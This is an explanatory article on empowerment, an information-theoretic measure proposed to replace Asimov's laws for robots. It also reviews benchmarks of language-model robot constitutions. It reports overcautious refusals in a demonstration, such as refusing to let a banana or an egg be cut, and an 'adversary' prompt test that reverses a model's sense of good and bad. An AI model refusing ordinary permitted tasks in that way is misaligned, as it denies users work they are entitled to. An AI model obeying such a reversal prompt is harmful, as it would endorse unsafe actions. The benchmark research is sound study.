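# Empowerment as a design principle for robot control and human–robot interaction

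## Fixed rules for robots and the proposal to replace them

In robotics and artificial life, empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it will later perceive. It is measured in bits. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and one whose actions make no difference to its senses has none. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 to give artificial agents a motive that does not depend on any particular task. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed it as a design principle for robots that share homes and workplaces with people, to replace the well-known rules for robots written by the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov.

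A robot's controller runs in a loop. At each time step, it receives readings from the sensors (cameras, a laser scanner, gauges in the joints) and selects an action, usually a command to the motors. The action changes the world, which changes the next readings. The state is the condition of the world at one moment, including the robot's own body, and the robot has access to it only through its sensors. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action based on what it perceives. Many robots also have a forward model, which predicts what the sensors will register next if the robot takes a given action in a given state. A robot can use a forward model to compare several actions before trying any of them, but it needs a separate standard for judging which is better.

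In a factory, the job determines what a robot should do. An engineer specifies the weld, and the controller only has to move the torch there. Salge and Polani ask more generally what a robot should do when nobody has specified a job, or when the job can be done in many ways.

### Asimov's laws

Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. In 1981 Asimov argued that the same demands apply to every tool people make, which should be safe to use, do what its user wants, and last. Salge and Polani call these aims safety, compliance and robustness, and want to keep them without expressing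 them as verbal laws.

"Runaround" is itself a story about the laws going wrong. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch a material that the human crew on Mercury needs, but the pool where it lies is dangerous for the robot. Speedy approaches to obey the order, retreats to protect itself, and ends up running in circles around the pool. It stops only when a man deliberately walks into the same danger, so that the First Law outweighs both the order and the robot's self-protection.

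### The argument against rules in words

Salge and Polani note that robots increasingly work beside people as servants, companions and co-workers, where they will run into situations that no programmer planned for. Prepared responses will not cover these situations, so a robot needs guidance general enough to give it a preference in them.

Such guidance has usually been expressed in language, and Salge and Polani doubt that a robot can use it in that form. To apply the First Law, a robot would have to work out what "harm" means in terms of its own sensor readings, and it perceives the world so differently from a person that the robot and the person may have no common language. It would also have to work out which of the countless facts about its surroundings are relevant to the rule, a difficulty that Daniel Dennett discussed in 1984 as the frame problem.

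Even if these problems were solved and a robot understood language as well as people do, the laws would still be ambiguous. Lawyers argue in court over what counts as harm, and people have spent decades interpreting the fairly simple sentences of the amendments to the US Constitution. Asimov's robots repeatedly interpret the laws in ways the human characters did not expect. The Second Law is the hardest case because it covers any order anyone might give, so following it requires an unambiguous grasp of language that even people lack.

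Salge and Polani conclude that a robot needs a standard that isn't expressed in words. They argue that empowerment qualifies because a robot can compute it from its own actions and sensors, using a forward model that looks only a short way ahead. The same definition applies to a wheeled platform and a humanoid, though the values it yields depend on the robot's body. A robot can also use empowerment to rank situations when it has no task.

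The last step of this argument is weaker than the ones before it. Dropping language removes disputes about what a word means, but somebody still has to decide what the measure should cover. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the designer chooses which sensors to include and how many time steps ahead to count effects (the horizon). If the robot's model of a person contains only the person's position, the robot will protect their freedom to move around but not their ability to see or speak. A designer who chooses the sensors is therefore still defining harm, but in a model instead of a sentence. The definition is explicit, and two robots with the same model will compute the same number from it. This is an improvement over a sentence, but the definition can still be wrong.

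Salge and Polani want any general guideline to meet three requirements. It should let the robot show initiative by generating new goals in new situations, rather than only reacting to situations on a list. It should give the robot a reason to prefer one action when several would achieve the task equally well. And it should not rely on the off switch alone for safety, since a robot may be performing a vital function when somebody presses the switch, or may need to act to prevent damage.

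In "Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics", Salge and Polani do not present empowerment as a complete account of ethical robot behaviour, or expect it to reproduce what the Three Laws would prescribe in each case. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main mission. They have in mind robots that act as servants and companions, and they expressly set aside designs that treat a robot as a self-preserving life form. Finding a moral problem that empowerment cannot settle is therefore not enough to refute the proposal, which should be compared with verbal rules applied to the same limited job.

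### Robots that can read their rules

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that this obstacle has since gone. Large language models, and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can now direct robots, and an engineer can give such a model a rule by putting the text at the start of its prompt. A list of rules used this way is called a robot constitution. AutoRT, a system for directing many robots with such models (Ahn and colleagues, 2024), already had one. It covered safety and the limits of the robot's body, and the language model used it to criticise its own plans. Sermanet and colleagues think it covered too few rare dangers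 because people had written it by hand.

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore generated constitutions from data and built a test for them, the ASIMOV Benchmark. It covers what they call semantic safety, meaning common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full, such as not putting soft toys on a hot stove or serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. Some questions begin with an ordinary photograph taken by a robot or a person wearing a head camera. A vision-language model proposes an edit that makes the scene risky, such as adding a small child, and an image generator carries it out. The first model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in that scene. Other questions begin with injury reports from about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments. The rest are dilemmas, some from science fiction. The benchmark contains almost three million instructions,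 but people labelled only 1,140, and the scores are based on those.

The score, called alignment, is the share of labelled instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human one. Guessing gives about 50%. Each constitution also goes through an "adversary" test, in which the prompt states that the model's sense of good and bad is reversed but that it must still follow the constitution strictly. This test is meant to separate the effect of the rules from what the model would have got right without them.

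Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) apply the method to fiction in a companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model recall the moments in 824 films, series, novels and scientific books when a robot or an AI made a critical decision, and write good and bad alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers. The evaluation uses 51 of the questions, with 264 answers, from six works including "Runaround". The decisions the fictional machines actually made match human judgement 21.2% of the time.

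Four of the constitutions they tested, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, make a useful comparison:

| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws after one automatic amendment | 650 | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
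| 128 rules generated from fiction, amended ten times | 309,457 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The top row is not strictly comparable with the rest because, without rules, the model had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, a vaguer question than whether it breaks a stated rule.

These results are strong evidence against the part of the 2017 argument that concerns understanding. Salge and Polani gave "do no harm" as an example of a directive that the robots of the day could not turn into behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues used those three words as a complete constitution, and the model agreed with the human raters 86.3% of the time. These scores come from answering questions, with no robot in motion, and judging a described action is easier than choosing one and carrying it out. Even so, a system that sorts instructions this well has some working grasp of "harm".

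Much of that grasp comes from the model rather than the rule. Three words give little guidance, and Sermanet and colleagues suspect that the high scores of very short constitutions mostly reflect the underlying model. The adversary test supports them. When the prompt reverses the model's sense of good and bad, agreement under the Three Laws drops by twenty points, because applying a rule against harm depends on the model's idea of harm. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" should hold up better under the same prompt, since applying it requires no notion of good and bad. Differences between ordinary models hint at the same dependence. On the injury questions, the Three Laws slightly lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, from 89.7% without rules to 87.6%, and slightly raised GPT-4 Turbo's, from 90.6% to 92.0%. With 163 human labels in that set, these differences amount to a few answers and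 are weak evidence.

Long and specific constitutions resist the adversary far better, as the bottom row of the table shows, but they are about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues concede that people would struggle to read and analyse such a document and that it slows the model down, yet they insist that humans must review any constitution before a robot uses it. Their compromise is a set of 32 rules in about 12,500 characters, which averages 82.3% over the normal and adversary tests on the ASIMOV Benchmark, compared with 84.3% for the best constitution.

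### Ambiguity, gaps and conflicts

The other half of the 2017 argument, that rules can go wrong even when the reader understands the words, holds up much better. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the people who build robot constitutions.

In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues connected a model with a constitution to a video call and let people show it objects on a table. The model allowed a user to cut a banana with a knife but refused when a hand lay on the board, under its rule against harming living things. On other occasions it refused to let anyone cut the banana, on the grounds that the constitution protected fragile items, and refused to cut an egg, on the grounds that an egg is alive. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense, but not the egg refusal, because people disagree about whether using animals for food is acceptable.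 Another generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would severely limit a household robot but might suit a healthcare facility. They conclude that no single set of rules fits every environment.

High benchmark scores provide little information about this kind of disagreement, because the scoring tends to leave it out. The 95.8% in the table covers only the 189 answers (71.5% of the set) on which all three human raters agreed. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this selection probably favours easier and less ambiguous answers. It is a reasonable way to test whether a model shares obvious human judgements, but it cannot show that the word "harm" is no longer ambiguous, because it leaves out the situations that people read differently.

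Fixed rules also have gaps. A robot that takes the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. Sermanet and colleagues try to close such gaps automatically. A language model invents a case that breaks a rule, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats the process. This improves many generated constitutions but can make other rules worse, so its effect has to be measured. One generated set of 32 rules rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds, averaged over the normal and adversary tests. On the same average, the Three Laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one amendment and to 67.7% after ten. Amendment did help a four-law version of Asimov's rules, which rose from 71.4% to 100% on a much smaller test of seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the robot's main model.

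Rules also conflict with each other. To assemble one constitution of 128 rules from fiction, Sermanet and colleagues had a language model compare each candidate with the rules already accepted. The model rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and kept about 6%. One generated rule, which came from the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, barred violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. A robot could have used that exception to justify a good deal of violence, and the rule's fifth amendment removed it. Because the method compares rules only in pairs, it can miss conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined. Speedy circled the pool because two laws happened to balance, and a list of 128 rules could produce many more such conflicts.

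### From reading a rule to obeying it

The worry about understanding also still holds for a robot's body and senses. In September 2025, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues released a second version of the ASIMOV Benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* and ran it on the leading models of that month. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The researchers also gave models a picture and a physical limit in plain words, such as that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg, and asked them to point to the objects it could safely handle. Across 164 such pairs of rule and picture, the models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with rules about the gripper's shape and type.

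The phrase "20 kg" is unambiguous, but the models failed to connect the sentence with what the camera showed and what the arm could do. This is close to Salge and Polani's point that a robot's perceptual reality differs from ours. Training seems able to fix this problem, unlike the ambiguity of words. Jindal and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before answering reduced the problem, and that further training on examples of such reasoning produced models that beat all the leading ones.

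Work in 2026 has moved from asking models about rules towards observing how they apply them. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the reasoning model that supervises a robot. Among other things, it measures whether that model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and describes a humanoid that stops when someone comes near and resumes only when the area is clear. These are Google's statements about its own product. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating robots that language models control, measures how often six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, refuse four unsafe instructions when given the tools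 to operate a two-armed robot.

*LabGuard* (2026) uses a more old-fashioned method to turn words into behaviour for laboratory robots. It pairs each of 203 safety rules, most of them from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements and experts, with a formal condition that a monitor can check while the robot works. The robot then doesn't have to interpret the rule, because people have already done so. Five annotators reviewed every rule and every paraphrase, and a simple majority decided what it meant. This is sensible for a laboratory, where the substances and operations form a fairly closed list, but it is hard to see how annotators could agree in advance on rules for everything that might happen in a kitchen.

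Developers do not seem to expect rules stated in words to keep robots safe on their own. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, none of which is a perfect barrier by itself.

### What the proposal puts in place of the laws

The case for a measure that doesn't rely on language is therefore narrower than it was in 2017, because the evidence now contradicts the premise that robots cannot make sense of a sentence about harm. The other premises hold up, and the one about unplanned situations has, if anything, become stronger. Parada describes robots that carry out tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that the more a robot can do, the more nuanced the notion of safety must be.

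Constitutions also leave much of Salge and Polani's three requirements unmet. In the 2025 benchmarks, a constitution is used to classify a proposed action as permitted or forbidden. This is useful, but it gives a robot no basis for choosing between two permitted actions. Some generated rules do require initiative, such as one requiring the robot to identify potential problems proactively, but the model has to decide what counts as a problem. Empowerment assigns a number to every reachable situation, so it can be used to rank permitted actions and can favour acting over doing nothing. The two approaches are compatible. Salge and Polani allow for combining empowerment with explicit rewards for particular tasks, and a designer could also use a constitution to exclude some actions and empowerment to choose among the rest, though neither of the 2025 studies tries this.

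Salge and Polani propose replacing the Three Laws with three versions of empowerment, which differ in whose actions and whose sensors they connect. Robot empowerment connects the robot's actions to its own sensors. A robot that keeps it high will tend to avoid breaking down and getting stuck, roughly as the Third Law requires. Human empowerment connects the person's actions to the person's own senses. A robot that acts to keep it high will tend to stay out of the person's way and remove threats to them, which falls within the scope of the First Law. Transfer empowerment connects the person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that keeps it high will stay where the person can influence it and will respond to them predictably, which serves part of the Second Law's purpose without requiring the robot to understand orders.

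## How empowerment is defined and computed

Robot empowerment, human empowerment and transfer empowerment are all computed with the same formula, applied to different pairs of actions and sensors. The formula comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how much information a noisy telephone line or radio link can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated a robot's surroundings as such a link, with the robot's actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the output.

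### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a sensor reading $S$ takes the value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no question is enough to find out how it landed. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of three bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because the result can usually be guessed.

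Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. Let $A$ be the robot's action and $S$ the reading that follows. An observer who doesn't know the action is uncertain about the reading by $H(S)$. Once the observer learns the action, an uncertainty of $H(S|A)$ remains on average. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$$

The subtraction removes variation that doesn't depend on the action. A robot facing a flickering lamp gets varied readings whatever it does, but knowing its action doesn't help predict the flicker, so the mutual information is zero.

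Mutual information also depends on how often the robot takes each action. A robot that always drives forward has a mutual information of zero even if its steering works perfectly, because its actions never vary. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can achieve.

### The definition

Empowerment is the channel capacity from a robot's actions to its later sensor readings, starting from a given state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, restate the 2005 definition for a robot that starts in state $r$ at time $t$ and takes $n$ actions in a row:

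$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n} \mid r)$$

The designer chooses the horizon, $n$, and the sensors. If the robot can push a box but has no sensor that detects it, the box adds nothing to the computed empowerment.

Because it is a maximum, empowerment measures potential influence, in bits, that the robot could have on its later sensor readings if it were free to act in any way. Salge and Polani stress that the robot need not exert this influence. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to score the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise states that the maximising behaviour does not predict what a person will do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the influence of an agent's actual behaviour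 effective empowerment. It is the mutual information without the maximisation, so it can equal empowerment but never exceed it.

The formula only makes sense if the actions cause the readings. Suppose a robot rolls in an awning whenever rain begins. In its logs, rolling in the awning will be strongly correlated with wet sensors a moment later, even though it doesn't make them wet. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention. The probabilities $p(s|a)$ must describe what happens when the robot takes an action chosen regardless of circumstances, as in an experiment.

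A robot's empowerment also depends on how well it knows its own state. If a machine has two buttons that swap functions on half of all days, a robot that knows which kind of day it is has one bit of empowerment. A robot that doesn't know has none, because as far as it can tell, each button is equally likely to do either thing. More generally, Philippe Capdepuy proved in 2010 that, on average, better knowledge of the state can raise empowerment but never lower it.

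### A robot on a grid

For example, a robot on a floor of square cells can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put, and its sensor reports which cell it occupies. Nothing is random, so the action fully determines the reading and $H(S|A)$ is zero. Empowerment is then the largest entropy the final position can have. Entropy is largest when all reachable cells are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number.

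| Position of the robot | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| Anywhere, with broken motors | 1 cell, 0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the robot where it is, so five actions produce only three outcomes. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell, as when the robot goes north then east or east then north.

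The corner also shows what the maximisation does. A robot that picks each of the five actions equally often will stay in the corner 60% of the time, which gives a mutual information of 1.37 bits. If it instead chose each of the two moves that leave the corner a third of the time, the three cells would be equally likely and the mutual information would reach its maximum of 1.58 bits. That maximum is the corner's empowerment however the robot behaves, and 1.37 bits is the effective empowerment of a robot that chooses uniformly among the five actions there.

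Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv first tested empowerment in a maze of ten by ten cells with a horizon of five steps. Scores ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells. Cells with high scores tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, even though nothing beyond the five-step horizon affects a cell's score. Salge and colleagues found this promising but warned that nobody had worked out when such a local score is informative about the whole environment.

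Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the robot has two actions, left and right, and each produces the other's outcome 10% of the time. If the robot chooses both equally often, the outcome has an entropy of one bit. Knowing the action still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate therefore reduces the robot's empowerment by almost half. If the outcomes swap half the time, empowerment is zero. If they swap every time, it returns to one bit, because the robot can still bring about either outcome by choosing the opposite action.

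### From a score to an action

A robot that chooses actions by empowerment uses its forward model first to predict the state each available action would lead to, and then to look ahead from each of those states and compute the state's empowerment. It performs the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. If an action could lead to several states, the robot averages their empowerment values, weighted by probability.

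With a one-step horizon, the robot's corner cell scores 1.58 bits and the next cell along either wall scores 2.00 bits, so the robot moves along a wall. It then steps onto the open floor, where moving again would not raise its score because every open cell scores 2.32 bits.

Salge and Polani use a cliff to distinguish having an option from using it. One side of the grid ends at a cliff instead of a wall, and a fall destroys the robot's motors but not the sensor that reports its position. Stepping off the cliff is a fifth distinguishable outcome, so a cell on the edge has an empowerment of 2.32 bits, compared with 2.00 for a cell beside a wall. The robot will prefer the edge to the wall because it has the option of stepping off, but it will not step off because its empowerment at the bottom would be zero.

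But if the footing is bad and one step in ten onto the edge ends in a fall, moving there scores at most 0.9 × 2.32 = 2.09 bits, so the robot will keep to the open floor. The designer doesn't have to program a penalty for falling, because losing all future influence already lowers the score. This works only if the robot's forward model predicts the fall. If the model treats the drop as more floor, the robot will drive over it.

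Always choosing the best next state is a greedy strategy, and it can get stuck. In a maze, the robot may move to the best cell nearby and stay there, even though a better one lies beyond a narrow passage. This is less of a problem for moving systems. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated pendulum whose controller compares five accelerations at each step and picks the one with the highest expected empowerment. In most settings the pendulum swings up and balances upright. It passes through lower-scoring states on the way because it can't stop at a higher-scoring one while it is moving. With enough computing power, the robot can also plan a route to the highest score in a region, or train a policy to maximise the sum of future scores.

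### Acting with and without feedback

The 2005 formula assumes open-loop control, meaning that the robot chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without checking its sensors until the end. In closed-loop control, the robot can adjust its later actions based on what it senses.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can be large. Suppose a gust of wind blows a robot one cell left or right at random, then the robot moves one cell left or right itself, and only its final position counts. In open loop, moving left takes it either two cells left of the start or back to the start, and moving right takes it either two cells right or back to the start. Half the time it ends up at the start, which doesn't reveal which action it chose, so its empowerment is 0.5 bits. In closed loop, the robot can observe where the gust put it and then either return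 to the start or move further away. Its final position always reveals which of these two plans it followed, so its empowerment is one bit.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to make the computation much harder, although Capdepuy had already shown a case in which it raised empowerment. Several studies from 2026 nevertheless use the closed-loop form, because it reflects what a robot can do when it responds to its sensor readings. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues replace the sequence of actions with a "skill", a label that selects one of many policies, each of which reacts to what happens. They also replace the reading after exactly $n$ steps with the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*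 keeps the individual actions and uses directed information, a variant of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states, because with feedback the states also influence the actions. The same robot can score differently under each of these definitions, so values should be compared only if they were computed with the same one.

### Exact computation

When the world is noisy, counting outcomes no longer gives the right answer, and a program has to search for the best action probabilities. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972:

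1. Give every action (or every sequence of $n$ actions) the same probability.
2. Compute how likely each sensor reading is overall, given those probabilities. Call this $p(s)$.
3. For each action, compute $d(a) = \sum_s p(s|a)\,\log_2 [p(s|a)/p(s)]$. This number is large if the readings that follow the action differ a lot from the overall mix.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
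5. Repeat from step 2. The average of $d(a)$, weighted by the action probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment, and the program stops when it no longer changes.

In the corner of the grid, $d(a)$ starts at 0.74 bits for each of the three actions that leave the robot in place and at 2.32 bits for each of the two that move it. A single update gives the three idle actions a probability of 1/9 each and the two moves 1/3 each. All five values of $d(a)$ then equal 1.58 bits, the correct empowerment for that cell.

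Noise makes the search longer. Suppose a robot has two reliable actions that lead to two different cells, and an unreliable one that leads to either cell at random. The estimates run 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and so on towards one bit, while the probability of the unreliable action shrinks from a third towards zero. An action with random effects adds nothing to the robot's influence here, and the algorithm gradually drops it. (In print, Salge and colleagues use the natural exponential in step 4, which is correct only with natural logarithms in step 3.)

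Empowerment is hard to compute mainly because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five possible actions at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, almost ten million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty. Each state also requires a separate search. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary planning methods, which can calculate the value of one state from the values of its neighbours, and concludes that the exponential growth limits the horizon in practice.

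Some methods save computation in discrete worlds by considering only some of the possible action sequences. Tom Anthony and colleagues proposed "impoverished" empowerment in 2011, which keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and then builds longer ones from the places where those end. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses a sparse random sample of sequences, which is fast, but applies this method only to worlds without noise.

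### Continuous movement

Real joints and cameras produce continuous values. A number with unlimited precision can store unlimited information, so a robot with perfectly precise motors and sensors would have infinite empowerment almost everywhere. The designer therefore has to specify the amount of noise. Dividing the readings into bins also avoids infinite values, but it creates false differences between states. If a program rounds positions to whole numbers, a robot that moves 0.2 units at a time will seem more empowered at 1.5, where a small move can change the rounded value, than at 1.0, where it can't.

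*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) kept the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm but replaced the exact sums in step 3 with random samples of each action sequence's possible outcomes. The resulting controller balanced models of a pendulum, a double pendulum and a bicycle without a stated goal, but it had to do its calculations offline. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rejected this combination of sampling and repeated updates as requiring too much computation for a robot in operation.

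A much faster approach relies on a special case. As *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) points out, there is no known formula for the capacity of an arbitrary continuous channel, but there is one for a linear channel with Gaussian noise. The approximation assumes that, near the current state, sensor readings change in proportion to the motor commands:

$$S = TA + Z$$

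The matrix $T$ describes how strongly each command affects each reading, and $Z$ is the noise. A standard factorisation of the matrix, called singular value decomposition, splits the channel into independent directions. Each direction $i$ has a gain $\sigma_i$. If the noise has a variance of one in every direction and the commands have a total power budget $P$, then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\sigma_i^2 P_i\right)$$

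(The gain is not squared in the version that Salge and colleagues print.) An algorithm called water-filling divides the power budget. It assigns power to the direction with the highest gain until a little more power would add as much capacity in the next direction, and then it assigns power to both.

The power budget can change which states have the highest empowerment. Suppose one state has squared gains of 10 and 0.1, and another has two squared gains of 3. With a budget of 0.1, the first state has higher empowerment (0.50 bits against 0.20), but with a budget of 10, the second does (4.00 bits against 3.33). Salge and colleagues observed such a reversal in their pendulum. When they gave the motor more power, the empowerment of the hanging position rose so much that the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up. According to them, a strong motor can reach every relevant position from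 below, so being upright adds little.

The method is quick because only the factorisation takes much computation, and it is still in use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies it to groups of agents, adding a matrix that selects which parts of the state to include. The method's weakness is that it assumes effects are proportional to actions. When a robot comes within reach of a movable object, it suddenly gains new options, and a linear approximation smooths out that change.

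### Estimates from neural networks

When the state has hundreds of variables, researchers train neural networks to estimate empowerment from experience. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende began this work in 2015. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a network called a decoder predicts which sequence of actions produced a given outcome. The more accurate its predictions, the more information the outcome must contain about the actions.

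In the earlier example, where two actions swap outcomes 10% of the time, a decoder that assigns the matching action a probability of 90% recovers the full 0.53 bits, while one that assigns it 70% recovers only 0.36. The decoder's estimate is a variational lower bound, so training can push it up towards the true value but not past it, and a badly trained decoder underestimates a state's empowerment. The 2020 study on stabilisation instead used LatentGCE, a method in which a network learns a representation simple enough for the Gaussian formula. LatentGCE needs training data that cover the possible action sequences well, which are hard to provide when a robot has many joints.

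SEE, the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, handles considerably larger problems. It trains two policies together. The first carries out skills from whatever state it starts in, and earns a reward when a classifier can identify the skill from the starting state and a later one. The average reward is a lower bound on the starting state's empowerment. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to move to states with high estimated empowerment. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy for a while and then tries a skill from the state it has reached, so it doesn't waste effort on states it never visits.

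Ji and colleagues tested SEE on Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game in which the agent observes 1,345 numbers and chooses among 17 actions. After a billion steps, the agent completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in a typical run. The best earlier method without external rewards completed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The SEE agent gathered wood, built a crafting table, made tools and fought off enemies, and early in training it built shelters at night. Ji and colleagues also tested SEE on a simulated four-legged robot with a ball (42 variables in all) and on a gripper with three cubes. SEE moved the gripper to the cubes and kept it there, and it moved the four-legged robot to the ball when only the ball's position counted. Mohamed and Rezende's method and LatentGCE mostly failed at both tasks.

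These results are good evidence that empowerment can produce sensible behaviour in large simulated worlds. They are much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, since nobody can compute the true values at this size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that high mutual information does not guarantee meaningful control. When they counted all 42 variables, one variant of SEE learned little beyond tiny movements that the classifier could distinguish. In the game they counted only the agent's inventory, because an agent with full control over its health could also make itself ill. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

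A robot can't always practise freely, so Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment from existing recordings alone in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. Their method learns 50 skills from logged transitions and computes how easily the futures they lead to can be told apart. With 50 skills, no estimate can exceed log2 50 = 5.64 bits. Garg and colleagues judged the results by eye because the true values can't be computed. In a maze, the scores peaked at the corridor junctions and fell in the dead ends. For a robot arm, the score rose as the gripper closed on a block and fell while it carried the block through the air, because the gripper had to stay shut to hold it. Four older estimators gave noisy or useless maps on the same data, and one returned nearly its maximum value everywhere. All these methods estimate an agent's influence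 on its own future, and estimating a person's influence from the outside raises further problems.

### Curiosity, entropy and the number of reachable states

Empowerment and curiosity both motivate a robot without giving it a task, so they are easy to confuse. Artificial curiosity rewards an agent for reaching novel states, being surprised or improving its predictions, and the reward fades as the surroundings become familiar. Empowerment, by contrast, needs a forward model that already predicts well, and it gives an agent in a familiar spot with many options no reason to leave. Salge and colleagues regard the two as complementary. Garg and colleagues provide some evidence for this. On three simulated tasks, an agent rewarded for novelty learned better when they added a bonus for visiting empowered states.

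Causal entropic forces are more closely related to empowerment. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed them in 2013 as a physical principle that drives a system towards states from which its possible future paths have the greatest entropy. The principle does not refer to an agent with sensors and actions. It counts variety in the future whatever its source, whereas empowerment subtracts the variety that the robot's actions do not explain.

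The number of reachable states differs from empowerment for the same reason. The table compares the quantities, in bits, for a single step. The entropy values are for a robot that picks its actions at random.

| Situation | Logarithm of reachable outcomes | Entropy of the outcome | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the grid, no noise | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| Two actions that swap outcomes 10% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
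| A teleporter that drops the robot in one of eight cells, whatever it does | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

A robot that maximised either of the first two quantities would head for the teleporter, but one that maximised empowerment would avoid it. Garg and colleagues' estimator reproduced this result in a maze with random teleporters, where its empowerment estimate dropped sharply at each teleporter entrance.

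Researchers had long suspected that empowered states are central, leaving a robot well placed for whatever comes next. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for noise. A state has high empowerment if the robot can choose among futures that are far apart as probability distributions. They also show that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task the robot learns about only later, as long as the possible rewards don't favour any particular direction. The guarantee fails for continuous states, where a robot can have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing on the later task, because futures that are easy to tell apart may still yield nearly the same reward.

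## The robot's own control and the human's control over the robot

Salge and Polani replace Asimov's Third Law with robot empowerment, which protects the robot only indirectly. The robot avoids both damage and corners because either would leave fewer of its actions able to make a difference.

### Why breakdown scores zero

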